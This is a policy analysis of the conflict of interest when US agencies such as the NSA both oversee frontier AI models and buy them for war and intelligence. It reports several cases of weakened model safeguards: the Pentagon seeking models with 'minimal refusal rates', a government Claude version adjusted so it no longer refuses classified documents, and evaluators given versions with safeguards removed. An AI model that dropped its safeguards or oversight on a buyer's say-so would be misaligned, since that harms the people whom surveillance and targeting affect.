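# Conflict of interest when the agencies that oversee AI also buy it for war and intelligence

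## What the conflict is and which restrictions it affects

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are trained by a few companies, called developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. US defense and intelligence agencies buy from these companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded all four contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

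Since June 2026, some of these customers have also helped decide which new models the government should examine before release. An agency that oversees a technology while buying or using it for its own missions is a dual-role agency, and the worry is that its interest in the technology will bias its oversight. That worry is reasonable but vague, because the bias could loosen some restrictions and tighten others. An agency that wants a hacking tool might approve its own use of the tool with little scrutiny and, for the same reason, try to keep everyone else from getting it.

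### The NSA's two jobs

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's agency for intercepting communications, hacking foreign networks and protecting classified US systems. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those with hacking abilities above a classified threshold. Developers can then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer may withhold its model from the government, but it can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA decides using a benchmark that developers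 can neither see nor contest.

The NSA is also a customer for AI. On August 27, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* cautioned that "access" could mean several things, from using a company's online service to running a copy inside a government system to testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't name the models the NSA uses or say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one.

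Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. According to Defense One, the New York Times reported that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was already using the model in offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site to adapt it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The newspapers disagree about whether the NSA has moved beyond experiments, but in both accounts the agency that rates models for dangerous hacking ability also wants that ability for its own hackers.

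A conflict of interest requires both a duty to judge and a stake in the outcome. A developer's lobbyist has a large stake in whether a model gets the covered label but has no conflict, because the lobbyist has no duty to judge the matter fairly. The NSA's director has that duty under the executive order, and the rest of the job gives the director a stake. Trump increased that stake the same month by ordering defense and intelligence agencies, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

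Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it, and honest people can have one. The reporting above does not show that the NSA has distorted a designation to serve its own interests.

The NSA should weigh its mission in its decisions, because it is a public body and its mission is a public good. Any sensible judge of a hacking model would count the intelligence the model could bring in. The conflict of interest becomes a problem when the agency gives full weight to its own benefits but less weight to other people's losses, or when it treats a loss that only the agency suffers as a loss to the country.

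### What US conflict rules cover

American law has a good deal to say about conflicts of interest, and almost none of it reaches this one.

The main criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a contract, application, determination or other particular matter in which the employee knows he or she has a financial interest. The same applies to the known interests of the employee's spouse, minor child or general partner, of an organization the employee serves as officer, director, trustee, partner or employee, and of anyone with whom the employee is discussing a future job. The official who appointed the employee can allow participation by deciding in advance, after full disclosure, that the interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity. The Office of Government Ethics can also exempt whole classes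 of remote or trivial interests by regulation.

An NSA official who owned shares in a developer would have a conflict of interest under section 208 when rating that developer's model. The section covers only financial interests, so it would not apply to an official who merely wanted the model for a colleague's operation against a foreign network, even if the NSA itself counted as an "organization" that the official serves.

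Separate rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's procurement rulebook, cover contractors' organizational conflicts of interest. The law firm Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* sorts these conflicts into impaired objectivity, biased ground rules and unequal access to information. A contractor has impaired objectivity if it reviews its own products for the government or helps an agency write regulations that may later bind it. Biased ground rules arise when a contractor shapes the criteria for a contract it could then compete for. Unequal access means a contractor has nonpublic information, obtained through the government, that would help it win a contract.

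The list would fit the NSA uncomfortably well if it covered agencies instead of contractors. The NSA helps build the benchmark, its director applies it, and the government gets an early look at the models that meet its threshold. But the list comes from Schwabe's description of a proposal that, like the older rules, covered only contractors. The Pentagon and two other agencies published the proposal in the Federal Register (2025) to carry out a 2022 statute. It would have clarified the older rules without changing their basic concerns, but it has stalled somewhat. The drafters of a wider procurement overhaul left it for a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* dates the start of formal rulemaking for that overhaul to June 23, 2026.

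The closest thing to a rule against agencies deciding matters in which they have a stake comes from contracting for building maintenance on military bases. Under a policy called Circular A-76, agencies compared the cost of keeping such work in-house with the price of contracting it out. At Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, a government team evaluated two contractors' proposals and rejected both. Fourteen of the sixteen evaluators held jobs that the contractors would have taken over. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and rules on contractors' protests, found a conflict of interest.

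The Office of Government Ethics disagreed, because a regulation generally lets employees take part in matters that affect their federal salaries as members of a group. GAO's general counsel replied in *Letter to OGE Regarding Conflicts of Interest in A-76 Cost Comparisons* (1999) that section 208 sets only a minimum. Procurement officials must also meet the broader standard of avoiding "any conflict of interest or even the appearance of a conflict of interest" in dealings between government and contractors.

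The Navy challenged this reasoning a few years later, after it had let the same employee and consultants write the description of the work and prepare the in-house plan for doing it. The Navy argued that its in-house team was not legally a bidder, that the detailed conflict rules mention only contractors, and that the law presumes government employees act in good faith. GAO's *Department of the Navy--Reconsideration* (2002) rejected all three arguments. GAO reasoned that conflict rules separate roles that require neutrality, such as setting the terms of a competition, from roles in which people may properly push for one side. The Navy's team leader had testified that the goal was to compete successfully. The presumption of good faith did not resolve the conflict, since people can skew ground rules without meaning to.

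GAO's reasoning applies to the NSA, but its decisions probably have no legal force there. Both decisions concerned contests between public employees and private bidders, under a standard for relations with contractors, and nobody is bidding when the NSA director labels a model. The Wright-Patterson evaluators' own jobs were also at risk, which is a more personal stake than a wish for better tools.

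Government Executive's *Feds can't evaluate their competition in A-76 studies* (1999) quotes the contracting officer in the Ohio case, who had foreseen the problem, as saying that no one else was available and qualified to do the evaluation. The NSA's defenders can make the same argument more strongly, since expertise in offensive hacking is scarcer than expertise in base maintenance. GAO did not accept the argument in 1999. The Army's guidance already offered a partial solution by letting affected employees advise an evaluation board without sitting on it.

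Recusal, the usual remedy for a personal conflict, doesn't help much here. PubK's *Moonlighting Mayhem* describes a dispute over a building-services contract in which a federal employee had a second, part-time job with the winning firm, and GAO accepted recusal as enough. That works when only one person has the stake, but when the stake comes from the agency's mission, the official who steps in shares it.

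### Own use, others' access, and safety

A dual-role agency can restrict AI in at least three ways: it can limit its own use of a model, limit other people's access to the model, or require the model to have certain safety properties, whoever uses it. The agency's stake affects each kind of restriction differently.

An agency has an incentive to be lenient about its own use of AI, because it gets the benefit of a surveillance or targeting tool while much of the harm from misuse or error falls on people outside it. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), explains why formal limits matter more than they used to. An NSA linguist fluent in every Arabic dialect would be so rare that the agency would save that person for the most important targets, which would keep surveillance narrow. An AI system that handles all the dialects at once removes that limit. Rostoum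 makes a parallel point about targeting, where the number of analysts used to cap how many targets anyone could consider. If a shortage of skilled people no longer limits surveillance and targeting, rules have to, and the agency has a say in those rules.

There are signs of the predicted leniency. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires its AI contracts to allow any lawful use of a model, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it, Defense One (2026) reported. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement slowing AI delivery unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject also left room for leniency. Its safeguards were more detailed, but it gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive them, as Toh (2025) pointed out in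 *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Trump's June memorandum, which replaced Biden's, forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads answerable for it, so the law still limits the leniency.

The agencies' stake may push them to restrict other people's access too strictly. A flaw that gives an intelligence agency a way into a foreign network is worth most while few others know of it. Once a model that can find the same flaw is on general sale, software makers will use it to find and patch the flaw, and foreign governments will use it to harden their systems or to attack American ones. The NSA also has a subtler incentive to set a low threshold for labeling a model as covered, because a lower threshold lets the government ask to see more models early.

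The NSA also has reasons to favor wider access to AI. It protects classified systems, and wide access helps defenders. It also depends on commercial suppliers, who need customers. Restrictions can affect the agency too. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration. The NSA's incentive to support strict rules should therefore be strongest for restrictions that exempt it.

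Safety properties are a mixed case, because a buyer wants tools that work. In its June memorandum, the White House asks for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines the terms sensibly. For example, it defines reliability as performing as required without failure, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The Pentagon has good reasons to insist on both, since it doesn't want a targeting model that malfunctions or that an enemy can hijack.

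The interests conflict over who should control a model. The same memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer worried about misuse sees the ability to shut a model off as a safeguard, while a commander in the middle of an operation sees it as a vulnerability. The interests also conflict over speed. In the January strategy, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model's behavior doesn't fully match what people intend. Refusals are another source of conflict. Hindustan Times noted that Anthropic adjusted its government version of Claude so that it would not reject classified documents, as the public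 version might. That change looks harmless, but it shows that a refusal can be a safety feature in one setting and a defect in another.

A defense agency will probably be a demanding judge of whether a model breaks down or leaks secrets, but a less trustworthy judge of whether the model should ever refuse the agency's requests.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the two opposite errors easier to see. All the numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

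Suppose an agency is deciding whether to use a model for a new kind of surveillance. The value to its mission is 10, and the expected harm to people outside the agency is 15. An independent judge gets 10 − 15 = −5 and refuses. If the agency counts harm to outsiders at half its true size, it gets 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 and permits the use. Any weight below two thirds flips the decision, because the harm then counts for less than 10.

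Next, the agency must decide whether the developer may release the model to the public. (Under the June order the NSA has no such veto; the example assumes one for simplicity.) The public benefit is 20 and the expected harm is again 15. An independent judge gets 20 − 15 = +5 and permits the release. The agency also loses 8 because it would no longer have the capability to itself, so it gets 20 − 15 − 8 = −3 and refuses, as it would for any such loss above 5.

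Wanting an AI capability makes the same agency too lenient with itself and too strict with everyone else. A reputation for toughness is therefore poor evidence of impartiality. An agency that blocks many releases may be as biased as one that approves all of its own projects, and the same agency may well do both.

The example depends on two assumptions that a defender of the NSA would dispute. The first is that only the agency bears the loss of 8. If the country also loses valuable intelligence when a hacking capability spreads, an independent judge should count that loss, and would refuse the release too once it exceeded 5. Much of the disagreement over release decisions is probably about the size of this public loss. The second assumption is that the independent judge knows the harm is 15. The NSA sees classified evidence that an outsider may not, so taking the decision away from a dual-role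 agency removes its stake but may also lose some of its knowledge. A judge who estimated the harm of the surveillance project at 9 would approve it without any bias, because 10 − 9 = +1.

### What makes a restriction credible

A restriction is credible if outsiders can expect the agency to follow it even when that means giving up something it wants. The outsiders might be developers, members of Congress, allied governments or people whose messages the agency could read. They learn much more from seeing the agency turn down the surveillance project in the example, and give up its mission value of 10, than from a rule against something the agency never wanted to do.

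The test has to be reversed for limits on other people's access. The agency loses nothing by keeping a model off the market and avoids a loss of 8, so even a firm restriction doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Allowing a release when it would rather have kept the capability to itself would be evidence that the agency was not just serving its own interests.

Secrecy makes either kind of evidence hard to get. An outsider who sees only that the agency in the example opposed a release cannot tell whether it put the public harm above 20 or only its own loss above 5. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds a related weakness at the NSA, whose director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. This would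 be a problem even if the agency had no stake in the decision, but a stake makes it worse because the uncaught mistakes would then tend to favor the agency's interests.

In at least one recent case, the NSA acted in a way that self-interest alone would not predict. On December 2, 2026, it announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, and it joined two other government offices in urging organizations to upgrade, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story. The NSA intercepts communications, so it could have benefited if organizations had kept using weak encryption.

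The NSA's warning is decent evidence that defense can take priority in the agency's internal decisions, but weaker evidence about what it would do with a capability that it alone knew about. The NSA could hardly have counted on keeping this secret for long, because the companies had made the discoveries themselves and at least one other firm, Cloudflare, had received a briefing. The agency also had other reasons to give the warning. It had been pressing for stronger encryption for some time, to guard against future quantum computers, and the secrets at risk include American ones.

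## Find out which oversight powers the buying agencies hold

An agency can give up or abuse only the powers it holds, so anyone judging the NSA or the Pentagon needs a list of who can restrict what. For each power, the list should show who sets the test, who runs it, who decides, whom the decision-maker only has to consult, and which of these bodies also buy the technology. The exact wording of the legal text matters, because a body that "shall" write a test helps determine its contents, while the writers can ignore comments from a body they only have to act "in consultation with".

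### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, the June 2 order that gave the NSA its labeling power, assigns the main work to three officials: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They had 60 days, until August 1, to write classified benchmarks of how well AI models hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, through the head of its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

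The power to decide is much more concentrated. The NSA's director makes the determination and must consult the cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and "other representatives of the Department of War, as appropriate". Treasury and Commerce are missing from that list. Commerce's absence is odd because it has the government's main civilian office for testing frontier models. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so a buyer makes the decision, with other parts of the same buyer among the advisers. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

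Read literally, the order has the director determine the threshold, the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes "covered". It doesn't say who runs the benchmark on a particular model and compares the result with the threshold. Defense One took the order to give the director the decision on individual models too, and it's hard to see who else would make it. But the order leaves open whether the director would rely on tests run by the NSA, CISA or Commerce.

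Accounts differ even on which agency leads. The order names Treasury first but appoints no leader. Ropes & Gray described a group led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, put the NSA first for the benchmarks and Treasury first for the framework. It also warned that the order leaves unclear the roles for technical work, including the benchmarking.

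The label has little legal force of its own. The order bans mandatory licensing and any "preclearance, or permitting requirement", so under the order a developer can refuse to hand over a covered model and release it the next day. Breaking Defense pointed out that nobody can opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, but the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that the developer withholds. After release, the NSA can buy the model as any customer would, and the purchase also lets it inspect the model.

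The ban covers only the order's section on frontier models, and another part of the order preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days later, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used one of those powers, export controls, and Anthropic suspended two models. Commerce, which neither fights wars nor intercepts messages, therefore holds the most forceful known power over releases. The Pentagon has a different coercive power, which is to designate a supplier a supply chain risk after formally finding that its products endanger national security. The designation bars those products from specified government work but doesn't stop the developer from selling to the public.

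In May, the White House's cyber office was drafting a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The June order does not include this requirement, which would have given the Pentagon more oversight power.

The order also told Treasury to consult the NSA and CISA in setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the patches. The White House announced the clearinghouse in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The NSA's hackers can make use of a flaw until it is patched, but the order doesn't settle whether the agency will see reports before the patches go out, or what it may do with them.

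### Thirty days with an unreleased model

After the government's 30 days, a covered model can go to "trusted partners," which are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that need it early to fix their defenses. The government therefore gets the model before the hospitals and utilities that early access is supposed to protect. Developers choose the trusted partners in collaboration with the government, which gives officials some influence over who gets a powerful model early.

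Terms of access could keep an agency's two roles apart, but the order gives few details about them. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves the limits on use to be defined in the framework. The order does not limit the 30 days to safety testing or forbid the NSA's testers from sharing what they learn with the NSA's hackers. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who suspected misuse would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

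A rule strictly separating oversight from buying would be hard to write, because testing how well a model hacks requires making it hack, and a good test of the danger is also a good product trial. The Congressional Research Service described the review period as time to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". A columnist in Semafor's *View* argued that the real use of the arrangement is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for offensive hacking and which it would want to keep private anyway. That is one writer's reading, but the order's text doesn't rule it out.

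An August remark by the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has the same ambiguity. He spoke of wanting access to all the models and ended with "and we're going to take advantage of that". He could have been speaking for an overseer that wants to test every model it might have to judge, or for a customer that wants to use them all. Defense One noted that the remarks didn't establish that the pre-release program was fully running. Kosiba also made a promise about use, that humans would "double-, triple-check" the agency's compliance with the law.

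### Commerce's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In the fall of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

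*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for testing, because evaluators learn little about whether a model could help with an attack if it refuses to try. But it also gives them a more compliant model than the public will ever get, and a military or intelligence customer may want such a model.

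CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across the government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security. The Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024, with the Pentagon and the NSA among its first members. The buyers thus have a second way to reach unreleased models, through a civilian office, and it predates the June order. The arrangement makes sense because the people who understand cyberattacks or nuclear weapons mostly work for agencies with a stake in them, but it makes CAISI's place in a civilian department weaker evidence that oversight is separate from buying than it looks.

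CAISI can test a model but can't stop its release, and it has little capacity for testing. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the office had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

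CAISI's independence is also in doubt, though the pressure comes more from the White House than the Pentagon. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Two former officials described a similar, informal arrangement to the Associated Press, which reported that some critics feared political appointees would soften CAISI's findings, while others hoped the office would gain attention and money. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross runs a buying agency, so the move doesn't by itself put CAISI under a customer, but it does weaken an office that could have contradicted the buying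 agencies.

CAISI has some role in the new pre-release framework, according to the Reuters story. The administration won't publish the document that defines that role.

### The secret framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day, its staff went through it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings.

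According to the sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could access it, and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

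If this account is right, the safeguards mostly govern who has access to the model. They protect a developer's secrets, and a log could later show whether someone from an operational hacking unit had used the model, but they wouldn't stop that person if the rules on use allowed it. A review by several offices also doesn't settle who prevails when they disagree, because the June order still gives the determination to the NSA's director.

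The order does not contain the restriction to closed models. This restriction excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they might include such models later. The exclusion is hard to defend as a safety rule because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. As a customer, however, the NSA loses only early access, since it can download the model on release day. The exclusion could therefore reflect a framework built around the government's access, but it could also reflect ordinary lobbying. Nvidia, a major American developer of open-weight models, had staff in the meetings, and its chief executive had met Trump the week before.

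CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. OpenAI is one known participant. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

Critics of the secrecy mostly accept a classified benchmark, because a published one would show attackers what the government looks for and let developers train their models to pass. They object instead to hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The administration's defenders replied that national security was at stake and that the document was still changing.

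Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) names four defendants: the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, and Commerce's export-control bureau. It seeks the framework's procedure, participants, terms and legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks. It also quotes an unnamed White House official who implied in August that the framework was unclassified but said that this was no reason to share it with everyone.

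The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter dated October 30, the administration withheld all 30 records it found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reviews the accompanying index, which lists the framework as seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which by law covers only properly classified information. This conflicts with the official's remark in August, unless someone has classified the document since or the official was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of early November.

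In another 28 records, nearly all emails, AI companies were told which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the national cyber director's office. This suggests that a White House office, not the NSA, handles at least the paperwork of choosing partners. The earliest email dates from June 25, more than five weeks before the framework was finished. Either officials were already treating some model as covered before the benchmarks were due, or "covered" is used loosely in the index to describe the improvised arrangements of June.

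### The October task force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and report on risks within 120 days. Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, as director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, in the Hindustan Times, lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as one of three vice chairs and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member. The other two vice chairs head the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the government's personnel office. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible part in the force.

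The task force is an advisory group, but it has started to supervise companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary accord that six companies signed on September 29, promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. On December 3, members of the task force met the signatories and set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

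A group led by the head of the intelligence agencies, with a senior Pentagon official as a deputy, now follows up on whether developers keep their safety promises, though the companies choose their own auditors and face no stated penalty for missing a deadline. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the two appointments show the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Officials could fairly answer that the accord deals with models that hack systems without permission, which security agencies know more about than most.

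### The list as of December 2026

The last column of the table counts only purchases for war, intelligence or hacking. Any federal agency can buy a chatbot for office work, but doing so gives it little stake in whether a hacking model reaches the public.

| Body | Part in the benchmark and the "covered" label | Other powers over developers | Buys for war, intelligence or hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
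| NSA | Co-writes the benchmark; its director makes the determination | Co-designs the framework; advises on the flaw clearinghouse | Yes |
| Rest of the Pentagon | Advises on the determination | Supply chain risk designation; a vice chair of the task force | Yes |
| Director of national intelligence | None in the order | Chairs the task force | Yes, through the agencies the director oversees |
| Treasury | Co-writes the benchmark; no listed part in the determination | Co-designs the framework; forms the clearinghouse | None reported |
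| CISA | Co-writes the benchmark; advises on the determination | Co-designs the framework | No; it promotes defensive tools |
| Commerce: NIST and CAISI | Advises on the benchmark; no listed part in the determination | Tests models under voluntary agreements | No, but evaluators from buying agencies can take part |
| Commerce: export-control bureau | None in the order | Can impose binding export controls | No |
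| White House cyber and science offices | Advise on the benchmark and the determination | Receive customer lists for choosing partners (cyber office); direct some CAISI officials (both) | No |

The "Yes" answers mostly concern the determination and the task force, while Commerce holds the binding power over releases. The buyers can still restrict models indirectly. If the NSA found that a model was dangerous, it could persuade Commerce to use its export controls, and Commerce would have trouble checking a finding that rests on a classified test.

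The table also treats the NSA as a single body, although its defensive and offensive staff want different things. In October, its AI security center co-wrote voluntary guidance with CAISI and CISA on AI agents that escape their operators' controls, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. If that center also ran the benchmark, independently of the offensive staff, the conflict would be milder than the table suggests, but the order doesn't require that independence.

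Most of the facts that would settle the matter are secret. They include the threshold, the models above it, who runs the test, the limits on use during the 30 days, and any objections by CISA or the White House to the NSA director's view. It is also unclear which agencies' evaluators have worked on which of CAISI's models. If Protect Democracy won its lawsuit completely, the public would learn the procedure and the trusted partners, and perhaps the limits on use. The threshold and the test results would stay secret, because the lawsuit doesn't ask for them and neither the NSA nor the Pentagon is a defendant.

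## Measure what the agencies buy and who depends on whom

The NSA and the Pentagon both buy AI and oversee it, but how much a restriction would hurt them depends on how they use it. An agency that has tried a model in a few experiments can give it up more easily than one that plans air strikes with it. Contract values can overstate or understate an agency's dependence on a model. The totals in press releases are usually far above what the government has committed to spend, and the government can pay almost nothing for a model that its staff use every day.

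### Ceilings and commitments

The best-known purchases are the four July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), capped each at $200 million. The awards pay for prototypes with uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept sued to obtain.

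A ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay a particular amount, and it better measures what an agency has bought so far. The Pentagon planned to pay the four companies as it ordered work, and an official wouldn't say whether it had ordered any, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

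The Pentagon valued its agreement with OpenAI at up to $200 million in June 2025 and obligated $1,999,998 at the time. On March 31, 2026, the obligated total was still $2.0 million, or 1% of the ceiling, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. HigherGov also lists a little-noticed $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training" between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. That agreement had committed more money than the $200 million one. The actual totals may be higher, because a public database may miss classified orders.

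Such gaps are normal in federal AI contracting. In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026) counted $7.2 billion in obligations against $91.8 billion in potential contract value, or about 8%. The Pentagon held 98.9% of the potential value, about $90.7 billion. Potential value is the most an agency may spend, so the Pentagon's share of the obligations could be quite different.

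The four frontier awards come to $800 million, less than 1% of the Pentagon's potential total. Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and other established contractors dominate the rest. Counting only the developers' own contracts therefore misses the models that reach the military inside another company's product.

### Versions made for government

All four developers sell government versions of their models, but the government label can mean very different things. *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, from Axios, quotes xAI as saying that Grok for Government offers agencies "the Grok family of products", which sounds like the usual models sold through a new channel. Google's Gemini for Government likewise packages the company's models for agencies. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its model's behavior so that Claude Gov would accept classified documents.

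The Pentagon wanted OpenAI to supply national security models with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document reported in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The document calls them "OpenAI Mission Models" but doesn't specify which requests they should stop refusing. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to rank targets for drone strikes.

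OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in their final contract. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later called it a draft. OpenAI's agreement of February 27, 2026, has a section with the same title, but the government blacked out the text, so the final wording is unknown. But OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase and the company rejected it, so the two sides agree that the Pentagon asked for it.

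Some loosening of safeguards is unavoidable, because a model that won't discuss weapons is of little use to an army. But an overseer who tests the public model may learn little about how the military's version behaves. CAISI's tests of models with reduced safeguards may reveal more.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven companies would put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the startup Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later. The approvals cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not give prices or say when the models would be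 available. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Congress had received almost no information about the terms.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He was referring to Anthropic, which is missing from the list.

The eight suppliers don't all provide the same thing. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle provide the computing services that models run on, though they build models too. Nvidia is contributing its open Nemotron models, and Reflection had yet to release a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. That leaves OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as the obvious replacements for Anthropic's most capable models.

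### A frontier model inside Maven

The data-analysis contractor Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which helps military staff choose targets, among other things. In its 2025 announcement, CDAO listed Maven among the platforms with embedded AI models, which let staff use a model where they already handle their data. Claude was one of the few models available in classified settings before May 2026, largely through Maven, as TechSpot reported.

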